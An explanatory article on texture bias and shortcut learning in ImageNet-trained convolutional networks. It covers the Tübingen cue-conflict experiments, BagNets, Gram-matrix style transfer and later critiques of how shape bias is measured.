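# Texture bias and shortcut learning: what Tübingen's vision research found about how neural networks generalise

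## What did researchers believe about object recognition in neural networks before these experiments?

Texture bias is the tendency of a neural network to identify a pictured object by its surface pattern, such as fur or elephant skin, where a person would go by its shape. Vision researchers at the University of Tübingen, in Germany, reported it in 2018 for networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. Two years later, with colleagues in Toronto, they grouped it with many other failures as shortcut learning, in which a network learns a rule that passes the usual tests but fails when conditions change. Before the 2018 result, most researchers had assumed, with good evidence, that networks recognise objects by their shapes, much as people do.

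### How a network learns to classify photographs

Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) were the standard image classifiers of the 2010s. A CNN takes in an image as a grid of numbers, processes it through layers of filters, and outputs a score for each class. A filter is a small grid of weights, often 3 × 3, that slides across the whole image and computes a weighted sum at every position; a further step sets negative sums to zero. The result is a feature map, which records how strongly the filter responded at each position. Filters in the next layer work on these feature maps, so they can respond to combinations of simpler patterns. Between some layers, a pooling step keeps only the largest response in each small patch, which makes the maps coarser and the network less sensitive to exact position. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review of the field in *Nature*, justified this design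 on the grounds that neighbouring pixels form distinctive local motifs and that a motif found in one part of an image could appear anywhere.

A training program, rather than a person, sets the filters. It feeds the network a small batch of labelled photographs, measures the error between the network's scores and the correct labels, and works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower that error. It then shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error and repeats the process with the next batch. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained an eight-layer network this way, 128 images at a time; seventy passes through the 1.3 million pictures took about 12 days on a single graphics card. The procedure reduces only the error on the labels and doesn't specify which property of a picture should produce the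 label, so the network can use any pattern that lowers the error.

The pictures came from a public contest. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe how its organisers queried image search engines in several languages and paid online workers to confirm that each photograph showed the right object. When they checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels. From 2012 the contest used 1,281,167 images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for the final test, in 1,000 classes. Of these classes, 120 are breeds of dog, so a good score depends partly on fine visual detail. The usual measure is top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the five the network scores highest. In 2012 a CNN entered by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton had an error rate of 16.4%, against about 26.2%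 for the runner-up, and within a few years CNNs dominated nearly all work on recognition.

The organisers gathered the validation and test photographs by the same method as the training photographs and divided them at random. Statisticians call such a test i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") because its images are new but come from the same distribution as the training data. An o.o.d. ("out-of-distribution") test uses images that differ from the training data in some systematic way. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses cows to show why the difference matters. A rule that detects grass and a rule that detects cows disagree about a photograph of a cow on a beach. But if nearly every cow in the training set stands on grass, the two rules will give nearly the same answers throughout an i.i.d. test, so the score can't show which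 one a network has learned.

Researchers measured ImageNet accuracy on test images drawn from the same distribution as the training images. This accuracy showed that networks had found features in the photographs that correlated with the labels, but not which features they were.

### The shape hypothesis

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) called the prevailing view the "shape hypothesis". On this view, a network's early layers detect edges, later layers combine the edges into parts such as wheels and car windows, and the last layers combine the parts into a car. LeCun and colleagues had likewise written that edges form motifs, motifs form parts, and parts form objects. In the same year as LeCun and colleagues, the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte wrote that the higher units of a network appear to learn the shapes that occur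 in natural images.

The belief that networks recognise objects by shape drew partly on biology. Psychologists had known since the 1980s that shape is the most important cue people use to recognise objects. (Here and below, a cue is a property of the object, while a feature is something the network has learned to detect.) Networks had also begun to look like good models of the visual brain. Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, compared them with the inferior temporal cortex, the region primates depend on to recognise objects. LeCun and colleagues cite a result in which the upper units of a CNN explained half the variance in the activity of sampled neurons there. It was therefore natural to suppose that networks, like people, rely on shape. The inference is loose, though. Shape and texture nearly always indicate the same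 object in ordinary photographs, so two systems can agree closely on such images while relying on different cues.

Zeiler and Fergus found more direct support by looking inside the networks. For a single feature map, they found the nine validation images that activated it most strongly, then ran the network's operations backwards to see which pixels had caused the response. Maps in the second layer responded to corners and edges, those in the third to textures such as mesh, those in the fourth to dogs' faces and birds' legs, and those in the fifth to whole objects in varying poses. They also slid a grey square across test photographs and tracked how the class probabilities changed. Covering a Pomeranian's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and if the ball in the picture remained visible, the top answer became "tennis ball".

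These pictures persuaded many people, and they do appear to show edges combining into parts and parts into objects. But a map that responds to dogs' faces may be responding to the arrangement of eyes and nose or to the fur around them. Covering the face with a grey square can't distinguish between the two because it hides both. One map in the fifth layer responded to the grass in the background of nine photographs whose foregrounds had little in common.

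Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, tested shape more deliberately. They compared how well 30 people and three CNNs named drawings of 61 everyday objects in colour, in greyscale and as plain silhouettes. The people saw each drawing for a tenth of a second. The networks had not been trained on drawings, but they named 80–90% of the coloured ones correctly, and the best network matched the human score. The networks' accuracy fell by about 15% in greyscale and by a further 30% for silhouettes. People also found silhouettes harder, but still named more of them correctly than the networks did.

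A further experiment used nine invented shapes that varied independently in outline (tall, square or wide) and in character (spiky, smooth or cube-like). People group such shapes by character. The upper layers of the CNNs did too, whereas simple pixel-based models grouped them by outline. Kubilius and colleagues concluded that networks "genuinely learn some abstract shape representations".

That conclusion is reasonably well supported. A silhouette is solid black inside its outline, so a network that names it correctly must be using the contour to some extent. But tests with silhouettes do not measure how much the network relies on the contour when fur, scales or paintwork are also visible, as they normally are.

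In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ritter, Barrett and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind tested whether a network favours shape or colour when the two cues conflict. They borrowed the test from child psychology. A psychologist shows a child an object with a made-up name and asks which of two others shares the name, one of the same shape or one of the same colour. Children tend to choose by shape. In the version for networks, the first image might show a silver tuning fork, the shape match a black tuning fork and the colour match a silver guitar capo. The first image took the label of whichever match was closer to it in the features of Inception, a CNN trained on ImageNet. No preference would mean a result of 50%, but the shape match was closer 68% of the time on photographs from the original psychological studies and 97% of the time on a set the researchers had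 collected from the web.

Ritter and colleagues called this a shape bias and found it reassuring. However, they had compared shape with colour, so their result did not show whether the network preferred shape to texture. A second result of theirs has held up better. They trained 15 copies of the network that differed only in their random starting weights. The copies reached almost identical accuracy, but the strength of their shape bias varied considerably and did not correlate with accuracy. Networks with nearly equal scores on an i.i.d. test could therefore differ in how much they relied on shape.

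Some evidence pointed the other way. In 2016, Ballester and de Araújo found that standard CNNs are bad at recognising sketches, which preserve an object's shape but not its texture. As Geirhos and colleagues later remarked, such findings were rather disconnected, and nobody had yet built a rival theory from them.

### Two laboratories in Tübingen

The rival theory came out of research on human and animal vision. Matthias Bethge, professor of computational neuroscience and machine learning at Tübingen, leads a group that originally set out to find the principles by which the visual system draws inferences from an image. The Werner Reichardt Centrum für Integrative Neurowissenschaften's *Computational Neuroscience* page traces this agenda to the nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz. Felix Wichmann runs a laboratory at the same university for psychophysics, the branch of psychology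 that measures how the physical properties of a stimulus relate to what a person perceives. In a typical experiment, the researcher shows an image for a fraction of a second, changes one property, such as contrast or noise, in controlled steps, and counts the correct answers. Because the method needs only stimuli and responses, researchers can test people and neural networks on the same images.

Robert Geirhos, the first author of the 2018 and 2020 papers, was then a doctoral researcher working with both groups. Wieland Brendel, a senior author on both papers, came from Bethge's lab. He now heads the Brendel Lab at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, and the lab still considers shortcut learning the main reason networks generalise badly.

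### Texture as a table of correlations

Before any of this Bethge's group had worked on a narrower problem: how to generate new samples of a texture from one example. By texture, vision scientists mean an image region whose statistics are the same everywhere in it, like gravel or bark. It may contain small shapes, provided they repeat; one bottle is an object, while a picture packed with bottles is a texture. Earlier models described a texture by a carefully chosen list of statistics, computed on simple hand-designed filters. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, used the filters of VGG-19, a CNN already trained on ImageNet, and needed only one kind of statistic, the correlation between the responses of different filters. For layer *l* of the network they computed

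$$G^l_{ij} = \sum_k F^l_{ik} F^l_{jk}$$

where $F^l_{ik}$ is the response of filter *i* at position *k*. The table of all these sums is called the Gram matrix.

Suppose a layer has two filters, one for stripes and one for orange, and the image has four positions. On a picture of tiger fur, the stripe filter responds with 2, 2, 0, 0 and the orange filter with 1, 1, 0, 0. The Gram matrix entry for the pair is 2×1 + 2×1 + 0 + 0 = 4. If the fur moves and the responses become 0, 2, 0, 2 and 0, 1, 0, 1, the entry is still 4. If the stripes and the orange occur in different places, say 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1, the entry drops to 0. The matrix records which features occur together but not where. Researchers still use it. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) compares the Gram matrices of several CNNs.

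To make a new texture, Gatys and colleagues started with an image of random noise and adjusted its pixels until its Gram matrices matched those of the example. They kept the network's weights fixed. Matching only the lowest layer produced little more than structured noise. Matching the layers up to the fourth pooling stage produced textures almost indistinguishable from the original, though very regular patterns such as brick walls sometimes came out wrong. The method failed altogether when the network had random weights, so it depended on what VGG-19 had learned from classifying objects.

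When Gatys and colleagues gave their texture-synthesis method an ordinary ImageNet photograph instead of a texture, it returned a scrambled version that kept the local detail but lost the overall arrangement. Yet the Gram matrices that the method uses to describe an image still contained enough information to recognise objects. Gatys and colleagues computed these matrices for every ImageNet training image and used them to train a linear classifier, which can only form weighted sums of the entries. With the matrix from the last pooling layer, the classifier reached 87.7% top-5 accuracy, compared with 88.6% for the complete VGG-19 network on the same validation images.

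A description without any global layout lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. However, a filter in the last layers takes in a large part of the picture and may respond to a dog's whole face. Summing over positions removes the information about where the face is but keeps the fact that there is one, so the result does not prove that texture alone is enough for ImageNet. It also shows only that VGG-19 could ignore layout with little loss of accuracy, not that it does. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) later addressed the problem of large filters by building networks that can use only small patches of the image.

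### Style transfer

The same matrices led to a technique that became famous for other reasons. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, whose method appeared in its conference version in 2016, showed how to render a photograph in the manner of a painting. They treated the responses of one higher layer, position by position, as the content of an image, and the Gram matrices of five layers as its style. Starting again from noise, they searched for an image that keeps the following total as small as possible:

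$$L_{total} = \alpha L_{content} + \beta L_{style}$$

$L_{content}$ is the squared difference between the new image's higher-layer responses and those of the photograph, and $L_{style}$ measures the difference between the new image's Gram matrices and those of the painting. The weights α and β set how much each term counts. They demonstrated the method by repainting a photograph of the Neckarfront, the riverside in Tübingen, in the style of paintings by Turner, Van Gogh, Munch, Picasso and Kandinsky. The buildings stay where they were, and the colours and brushwork come from the painting.

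Gatys and colleagues acknowledged that their method does not completely separate content from style. Usually no image matches the content of one source and the style of another exactly, and heavy emphasis on style leaves hardly anything of the photograph. They still expected the method to be useful in psychophysics, because it lets an experimenter vary an image's content and appearance independently. Neither source has to be a work of art. Given a photograph of a cat for content and a close-up of elephant skin for style, the method produces a picture with the shape of a cat and the texture of an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues showed pictures of this kind to both networks and people.

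## Do ImageNet-trained networks recognise objects by texture rather than shape?

For networks to recognise objects by texture, texture must carry enough information to sort ImageNet's photographs into their classes, and networks trained on those photographs must rely on it even though shape is also available. The Gram-matrix classifier of 2015 did not settle even the first point, because its filters covered too much of the image. Brendel and Bethge's small-patch networks were a cleaner test of it.

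### What small patches are enough for

They called these networks BagNets, after the "bag of words" method of sorting documents, which counts how often each word occurs and ignores their order. Before deep learning, vision researchers classified images in much the same way, by counting small image fragments, and reached up to 75% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet.

A BagNet is a modified ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN. In an ordinary ResNet-50, each 3 × 3 filter combines neighbouring positions in the layer below, so the region that affects a unit grows from layer to layer until it covers much of the image. Brendel and Bethge replaced most of these filters with 1 × 1 filters, which take input from one position and so don't widen the region. Depending on the version, a unit in the last layer responds to a patch of 9 × 9, 17 × 17 or 33 × 33 pixels in a 224 × 224 image.

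For each patch the network computes 2,048 features, and a linear classifier converts them into a score for each of the 1,000 classes. The score of the whole image for class *c* is the average over all patches:

$$s_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} w_c \cdot f(x_p)$$

Here $x_p$ is patch *p*, $f(x_p)$ its features, $w_c$ the classifier's weights for class *c*, and *N* the number of patches. The formula does not depend on where a patch lies or what lies next to it. Brendel and Bethge point out that an image of five unconnected wheels would therefore carry more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a real bicycle.

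Geirhos and colleagues give these top-5 accuracies for the three versions and for an unmodified ResNet-50:

| Largest region the network can combine | Share of the image area | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 pixels | 0.2% | 70.0% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 0.6% | 80.3% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 2.2% | 86.4% |
| Whole image (ResNet-50) | 100% | 92.9% |

The figures in the original BagNet paper are slightly higher, at 80.5% for 17 pixels and 87.6% for 33. Patches of 17 pixels were enough to match AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 contest for Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton. A network can therefore do well on ImageNet without any information about how the parts of an object fit together. Using the whole image instead of 33-pixel patches still cuts the error rate by nearly half, from 13.6% to 7.1%.

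Because a BagNet's decision is a plain average over image patches, Brendel and Bethge could also list the patches that contributed most to each class. For the tench, a large fish, the model relied on human fingers against a greenish background, since anglers tend to hold the fish up for the camera. It identified book jackets mainly by the text on the cover, and so confused them with printed T-shirts. It relied on beaks for flamingos, and on the place where the suit meets the neck for bridegrooms. In photographs of animals, much of the evidence came from eyes and legs.

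A beak or a finger is a small shape rather than a texture under the Tübingen definition, which requires a texture to have the same statistics everywhere in a region. BagNets therefore show that local detail is enough for good accuracy, but local detail includes small shapes as well as textures. The distinction between the two is blurred, however. Kriegeskorte, who had put forward a version of the shape hypothesis in 2015, said in Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* that one can think of texture as "shape at a fine scale". Geirhos's own example, in a 2019 interview with The Register, was a tyre pattern that appears only in photographs of cars, so a network that detects it doesn't need to check the car's outline.

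### Do ordinary networks work like BagNets?

A BagNet can only use patches, so its accuracy doesn't show how an unrestricted network reaches its answers. Brendel and Bethge looked for signs that standard networks behave similarly. They first scrambled photographs with the texture-synthesis method of Gatys and colleagues, which keeps local detail but destroys the layout. People find such images much harder to recognise, but the accuracy of VGG-16, a slightly smaller version of VGG-19, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%.

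They also tested whether the effect of one part of an image on a network's score depends on distant parts. In a BagNet, blanking out two well-separated patches together lowers the score by exactly the sum of the drops from blanking out each one alone. VGG-16 came close to this for patches more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks deviated more, which means they combine information over longer distances.

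Brendel and Bethge took the hundred 8 × 8-pixel squares that mattered most to the 33-pixel BagNet, about an eighth of the picture, and masked them in images shown to other networks. The average probability of ResNet-50's leading class fell to 0.29. Masking the regions chosen by four established methods, all of which use ResNet-50's inner workings, lowered it only to between 0.38 and 0.55. ResNet-50 evidently needs the regions that a BagNet uses. But two networks can depend on the same region for different reasons, one for the fur on a cat's head and the other for the outline of the ears.

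These results make VGG-16 look rather like a BagNet, and ResNet-50 less so. The scrambling test wasn't possible with ResNet-50 because the texture-synthesis method does not work on its architecture, for reasons nobody fully understood. None of these tests put the texture of one class in conflict with the shape of another.

### The Tübingen experiment

According to Quanta Magazine, the idea for such a test came from work on noisy images. The Tübingen researchers had found that networks trained on one kind of image noise failed on another kind that looked practically the same to people. Geirhos reasoned that even a little noise disrupts an image's local structure but leaves the object's shape mostly intact. If networks relied on local structure, that would explain their trouble with noise. Geirhos and colleagues called this the "texture hypothesis" and compared it with the shape hypothesis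 by testing people and four CNNs trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

People can't search through 1,000 classes in a second or two, so the experiment used 16 everyday categories: five animals (cat, dog, bear, bird and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six household objects (knife, bottle, oven, chair, clock and keyboard). The researchers used WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, to map the networks' answers to these categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

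Each trial lasted 2.2 seconds. A small square appeared for 300 milliseconds to fix the person's gaze, followed by the image for 200 milliseconds and a pattern of strong random noise for another 200. A grid of 16 icons then stayed on the screen for 1.5 seconds, and the person clicked on one. The noise was meant to limit feedback, in which later stages of the visual system send signals back to earlier ones. The four CNNs only pass signals forward, so without the noise people would have had an advantage unrelated to shape or texture. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) had used the same timing and the same kind of icon screen.

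Participants sat in a dark cabin with their chins on a rest. They first practised on 320 ordinary photographs, with a beep after each mistake. For the main experiments, the instructions were neutral. The researchers asked participants to click on the category they saw and to guess if unsure, and told them there was "no right or wrong answer". Ninety-seven people took part, each in only one experiment, and together they completed 48,560 trials.

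These totals cover nine experiments of very different sizes. The main test of shape against texture had ten participants and 12,800 trials, and two repetitions with other instructions added another 25,600 trials. Ten participants is a small group but normal for psychophysics, where each person completes many trials.

### Removing one cue at a time

The experiments began with 160 colour photographs of single objects on a white background, ten for each category, and 48 pictures of textures, three for each category. For animals, a texture was a full-frame patch of skin or fur. Manufactured objects rarely have such a distinctive surface, so the researchers used pictures crowded with copies of the object, such as shelves of bottles. They kept only photographs and textures that all four networks classified correctly. Otherwise, a network that later failed to follow a cue might simply have been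 unable to recognise it.

Geirhos and colleagues then made greyscale, silhouette and line-drawing versions of the 160 photographs. The accuracies were as follows:

| Images | Four networks | People |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale photographs | 97–100% | 98% |
| Black silhouettes | 44–54% | 75% |
| Edges only | 18–40% | 87% |
| Textures only | 100% | 90% |

Removing colour made almost no difference to people or networks, but removing texture reduced the networks' accuracy far more than people's. Edge drawings show an object's outline, as silhouettes do, but also the contours inside it, such as the spokes of a wheel or the numbers on a clock. People did better with this extra information than with silhouettes, while all four networks did worse.

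The networks' poor scores on edge drawings may reflect the strangeness of the drawings more than the absence of texture, so Geirhos and colleagues did not conclude that the networks can't use shape. The networks had learned from photographs, whereas an edge drawing is nearly all white, with thin black lines and no shading. CNNs often fail when the overall statistics of an image change, whichever cue they rely on. The silhouettes are also unlike photographs, but the networks still named about half of them correctly, where guessing among 16 categories would give 6%. This agrees with Kubilius and colleagues' earlier finding that networks can make some use of an outline.

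### Setting the two cues against each other

The decisive experiment therefore needed reasonably natural-looking images whose shape and texture came from different categories. Geirhos and colleagues made them by style transfer, using one of the object photographs as content and one of the texture pictures as style. They combined every shape category with every texture category five times, which gave 16 × 16 × 5 = 1,280 images. They excluded from the analysis the 80 images in which the two categories matched, such as a bicycle shape with a bicycle texture, which left 1,200 cue-conflict images.

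The best-known example is an image of a cat with elephant skin. ResNet-50 classified the original cat photograph as "tabby cat" with 71% probability and the close-up of elephant skin as "Indian elephant" with 81%. For the combined image, its top prediction was "Indian elephant" at 64%, followed by "indri" (a kind of lemur) and "black swan".

To summarise the results over all images, Geirhos and colleagues counted the answers that matched the shape and those that matched the texture. The shape bias is the share of shape answers among the two:

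$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{shape}}{N_{shape} + N_{texture}}$$

A value of 100% means that all the answers that matched either cue matched the shape, and 50% means no preference. "Bias" and "preference" here refer only to how the answers divide between shape and texture when the two cues conflict.

Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, ran a ResNet-50 on the same 1,200 images. Its answer matched either the shape or the texture on 67.3% of them, or about 808 images. Roughly 180 of these answers matched the shape and 628 the texture, so the shape bias was 180 / 808, or 22.3%. The formula leaves out the other 392 images, on which the network gave some third answer, such as "truck" for a cat with elephant skin.

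In the original experiment, people had a shape bias of 95.9%. All the networks were below 50%, with AlexNet at 42.9%, GoogLeNet at 31.2%, ResNet-50 at 22.1% and VGG-16 at 17.2%. Geirhos and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much deeper network (ResNet-152), a wide one and a very compact one. It also appeared in a network trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs, so it wasn't specific to ImageNet.

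Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), a group at Stanford and Google, independently repeated the measurement in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained their own copies of three of the networks and reported shape and texture matches separately. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

| | Shape bias, original test | Shape bias, repeat | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture | Answers matching neither |
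|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | – | – | – | – |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 28.2% | 16.4% | 41.8% | 41.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | – | – | – | – |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 39.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 11.2% | 7.6% | 60.1% | 32.3% |

The repeat confirms the main result and the order of the three networks. It also suggests some caution about exact values, since AlexNet's shape bias differs by almost 15 points between two copies of the same design. The gap between networks and people is far larger, with even the highest network figure, AlexNet's 42.9%, 53 points below the human one.

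Shape had some influence on the networks. In the repeat, ResNet-50 gave an answer other than the texture class on 51.6% of the images, and about 23% of those answers named the shape class. Random guessing among the 15 remaining categories would have named it about 7% of the time. Hermann and colleagues also found that the later layers of a network contain more information about shape than its answers reflect. The experiment tests which cue decides the answer, and a network may well represent the other cue without using it to answer.

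### How far the result can be trusted

Geirhos and colleagues conceded that a substantial fraction of the cue-conflict images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise. A computer had combined randomly chosen pictures, and some combinations came out badly. This affects how to interpret the shape bias, which leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. If a network named the shape on ten images, never named the texture, and was wrong on the other 1,190, its shape bias would be 100%. No network in the experiment came close to that extreme, but a figure that omits a third or more of the answers should be reported with the match rates.

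The images are probably better than the concession suggests. Gavrikov and colleagues gave the same 1,200 pictures to 19 vision-language models, which combine an image network with a language model. All 19 models missed both the shape and the texture on only six pictures, so nearly every picture contained at least one cue that some model could identify. A CNN can also score highly on the images, since a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet repainted with random textures, reached 81%.

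The choice of source pictures may have slightly widened the gap between networks and people. The researchers selected textures that all four networks named correctly, but people named only 90% of them correctly, and people are unlikely to choose a texture they don't recognise. This could explain only a small part of the difference, though, because people followed the shape in nearly 96% of the answers that matched either cue. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise the more basic objection that the test forces a choice between conflicting cues.

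### Three control experiments

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether people had followed the shape because they took "object category" to mean shape, and would have followed the texture just as easily if asked. They showed the same 1,280 images to two new groups of ten people and told one group to ignore the textures and click on the shape. That group's results were almost identical to those under neutral instructions, as was its median response time (827 milliseconds against 828), so people apparently go by shape without being asked.

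The other group had instructions to ignore the shapes and click on the texture. They responded more slowly, with a median time of 942 milliseconds, and still showed a substantial shape bias. So the instructions alone don't explain the human preference for shape. People find it very hard to ignore shape even when they try, at least when they see the picture for only a fifth of a second.

The remaining control addressed how the images were made, because style transfer relies on a CNN trained on ImageNet and might produce textures that suit such networks especially well. Geirhos and colleagues therefore made a second kind of conflict image without style transfer, by cutting the silhouette of one object out of a picture of another object's texture. Thirty-two people saw 160 of these images each. People again relied mostly on shape, but the networks' texture bias was weaker than before.

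That result fits the texture hypothesis least well. Geirhos and colleagues considered the filled silhouettes much harder to interpret because they don't separate shape from texture cleanly. An outline filled with clock faces contains many complete clock shapes, and the only trace of the other object is its border. The objection is reasonable, but it also applies in part to the style-transfer images, because their textures for manufactured objects came from the same crowded pictures. At the least, the strength of the texture bias depends on how researchers construct the conflict between shape and texture.

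Psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, had independently made filled silhouettes and reached a less one-sided result. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested VGG-19 on 40 of them, including a teapot with the surface of a golf ball and a camel with zebra stripes. The network's first answer matched the shape for five images and the texture for four. The Tübingen formula would give a shape bias of 56%, but based on only nine of the 40 images. VGG-19 also had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of 16 broad categories, which makes a match with either cue less likely.

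The probabilities the network gave to the two correct labels can be compared for all 40 images. The texture label had the higher probability on 23 and the shape label on 17. The shape label was ahead in 14 of 20 cases for manufactured objects, but in only three of 20 for animals. A single overall figure for shape bias can hide such differences, and a set of images with more tools and fewer animals might well produce a higher figure.

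Baker and colleagues then separated global shape, the overall arrangement of an object's contours, from the local detail along those contours. When they disrupted the global shape but kept the local detail, people recognised only 28% of the objects, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When they altered the local detail but kept the global shape, people had no difficulty, but the networks could no longer classify the objects correctly. Texture played no part in this comparison, so the results suggest that the networks rely on small-scale structure even in an object's outline. This is consistent with the BagNets, which reached high accuracy partly by using beaks and fingers as well as fur. It also explains how a CNN can recognise some silhouettes without using the object's overall shape.

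## Was the test of shape against texture sound?

Geirhos and colleagues reported a shape bias of 22% for ResNet-50 and 96% for people. They used 1,200 artificial pictures, had people answer by choosing from a screen of icons, and calculated the bias as a ratio. Critics have since objected to all three choices. Some objections affect only the size of the gap between networks and people, but Burgert and colleagues reject the conclusion itself. They argue that CNNs trained on ImageNet rely mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts, and much less on texture.

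### Pictures, backgrounds and icons

Burgert and colleagues argue that the cue-conflict images did not isolate texture. Style transfer also carried over colour and pieces of contour, so a boat repainted with a picture of chairs contains recognisable bits of chair. It also spread the texture across the background as well as the object. A CNN adds up evidence from every position, which gives this texture an advantage over a shape that appears once. They also object that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the shapes of objects. Someone who noticed both a cat and elephant skin might have clicked on the cat because the elephant icon showed an elephant's outline and not its skin.

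The objection about backgrounds is the easiest to test, and Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) had already tested it in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*. In the child studies that inspired their work, the texture stays inside the object, so they laid a white mask over the background of the cue-conflict images and varied its opacity in six steps, from invisible to solid white.

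Each trial used three images: a reference, a second image with the same shape and a third with the same texture. Tartaglini and colleagues fed all three to a network, took the features from its second-to-last layer, and counted a shape choice if the shape match was closer to the reference. Every trial counted, whereas the original test discarded some answers. With the original backgrounds, ResNet-50 chose the shape match only 2% of the time. With white backgrounds it chose shape slightly more often than texture, and several other networks did so 70–80% of the time. The pattern was very similar when they scored ordinary classifications by the 2018 method, so the new scoring can't explain the change.

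Some of this preference for shape has little to do with recognising objects. An untrained ResNet-50, with random weights, also favoured the shape match. Tartaglini and colleagues suspected that it was responding to overlapping pixels, since the two silhouettes had the same size and position. When they moved the objects to random places, the trained networks still chose shape more often than texture. A further experiment used 256 invented objects, made by combining 16 simple shapes with 16 textures. Here the preference for shape was weaker, and some networks preferred texture when the objects were large. But the trained ResNet-50 still chose shape more often than the untrained one, which suggests that it had learned something about shape from ImageNet.

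In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) repeated the background masking on 86 networks and found that accuracy-corrected shape bias rose consistently and substantially. Masking raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised images did.

A network's shape bias therefore depends heavily on what surrounds the object, and the 22% figure describes ResNet-50 on one kind of picture. But people saw the same full-frame textures and still followed the shape. The difference in behaviour is real, but Tartaglini and colleagues suggest another possible cause, which is that networks have trouble separating an object from its background when the same pattern covers both.

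### What the ratio leaves out

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to the scoring. Suppose one network names the shape on 8% of the images and the texture on 2%, while another names the shape on 80% and the texture on 20%. Their shape biases are identical:

$$\frac{8}{8+2} = \frac{80}{80+20} = 80\%$$

Shape bias measures how much a network relies on shape relative to texture, so two networks can have the same shape bias even if one is ten times as sensitive to both cues. A rising shape bias may therefore mean only that a network has become worse at recognising textures.

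Restricting the permitted answers also affects the results. An ImageNet network chooses among 1,000 classes, but the 2018 test considered only those belonging to its 16 categories. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, the test records "cat", because rabbits are not among the 16 categories. The network may then get credit for recognising a shape it had missed. On average across many CNNs, the restriction raises the share of correctly named shapes from 4% to 20%, and that of textures from 21% to 30%.

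These large changes in accuracy do little to support the case against texture bias. Kim and colleagues report a shape bias for ResNet-50 of 22% with the restricted labels and 18 or 19% with all 1,000, so the full list, if anything, makes the preference for texture slightly stronger. The low accuracies do show that CNNs rarely recognise either cue in these pictures well enough to name it without the restricted list.

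People have trouble naming the textures in cue-conflict images too. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in each image. They named 78% of the shapes correctly but only 42% of the textures. Their agreement on the textures was 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the original experiments, people had named 90% of the unmixed textures correctly, so much of the difficulty seems to come from the mixing.

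This weakens the human side of the comparison more than the icons do. People can't choose a texture they don't recognise, so their shape bias of 96% partly reflects which cue they could recognise. In the control experiment, people still favoured shape when told to click on the texture, and another possible explanation is that some of them couldn't tell what the texture was.

### Measuring each cue separately

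As a replacement, Kim and colleagues built a test called REFINED-BIAS, in which shape and texture never appear in the same image. It has 300 images in each of 20 categories, ten with a distinctive shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. For a shape image, a program isolates the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. For a texture image, it cuts patches from inside the object, away from the outline, and rearranges them. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, while CNNs averaged 46% and 63% respectively.

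The score uses the position of the correct label in the network's ranking of all 1,000 classes:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Here $r_i$ is the rank of the correct label for image *i* and *N* is the number of images. For three images whose correct labels rank first, second and fourth, the sensitivity is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3 = 0.58. Sensitivity is calculated separately for the shape images and the texture images, so a network can score well on both or badly on both.

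ResNet-50 scored 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture, so by this measure it can use either cue about equally well. The BagNet limited to 9-pixel patches scored 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture, as expected of a network that can't detect an outline.

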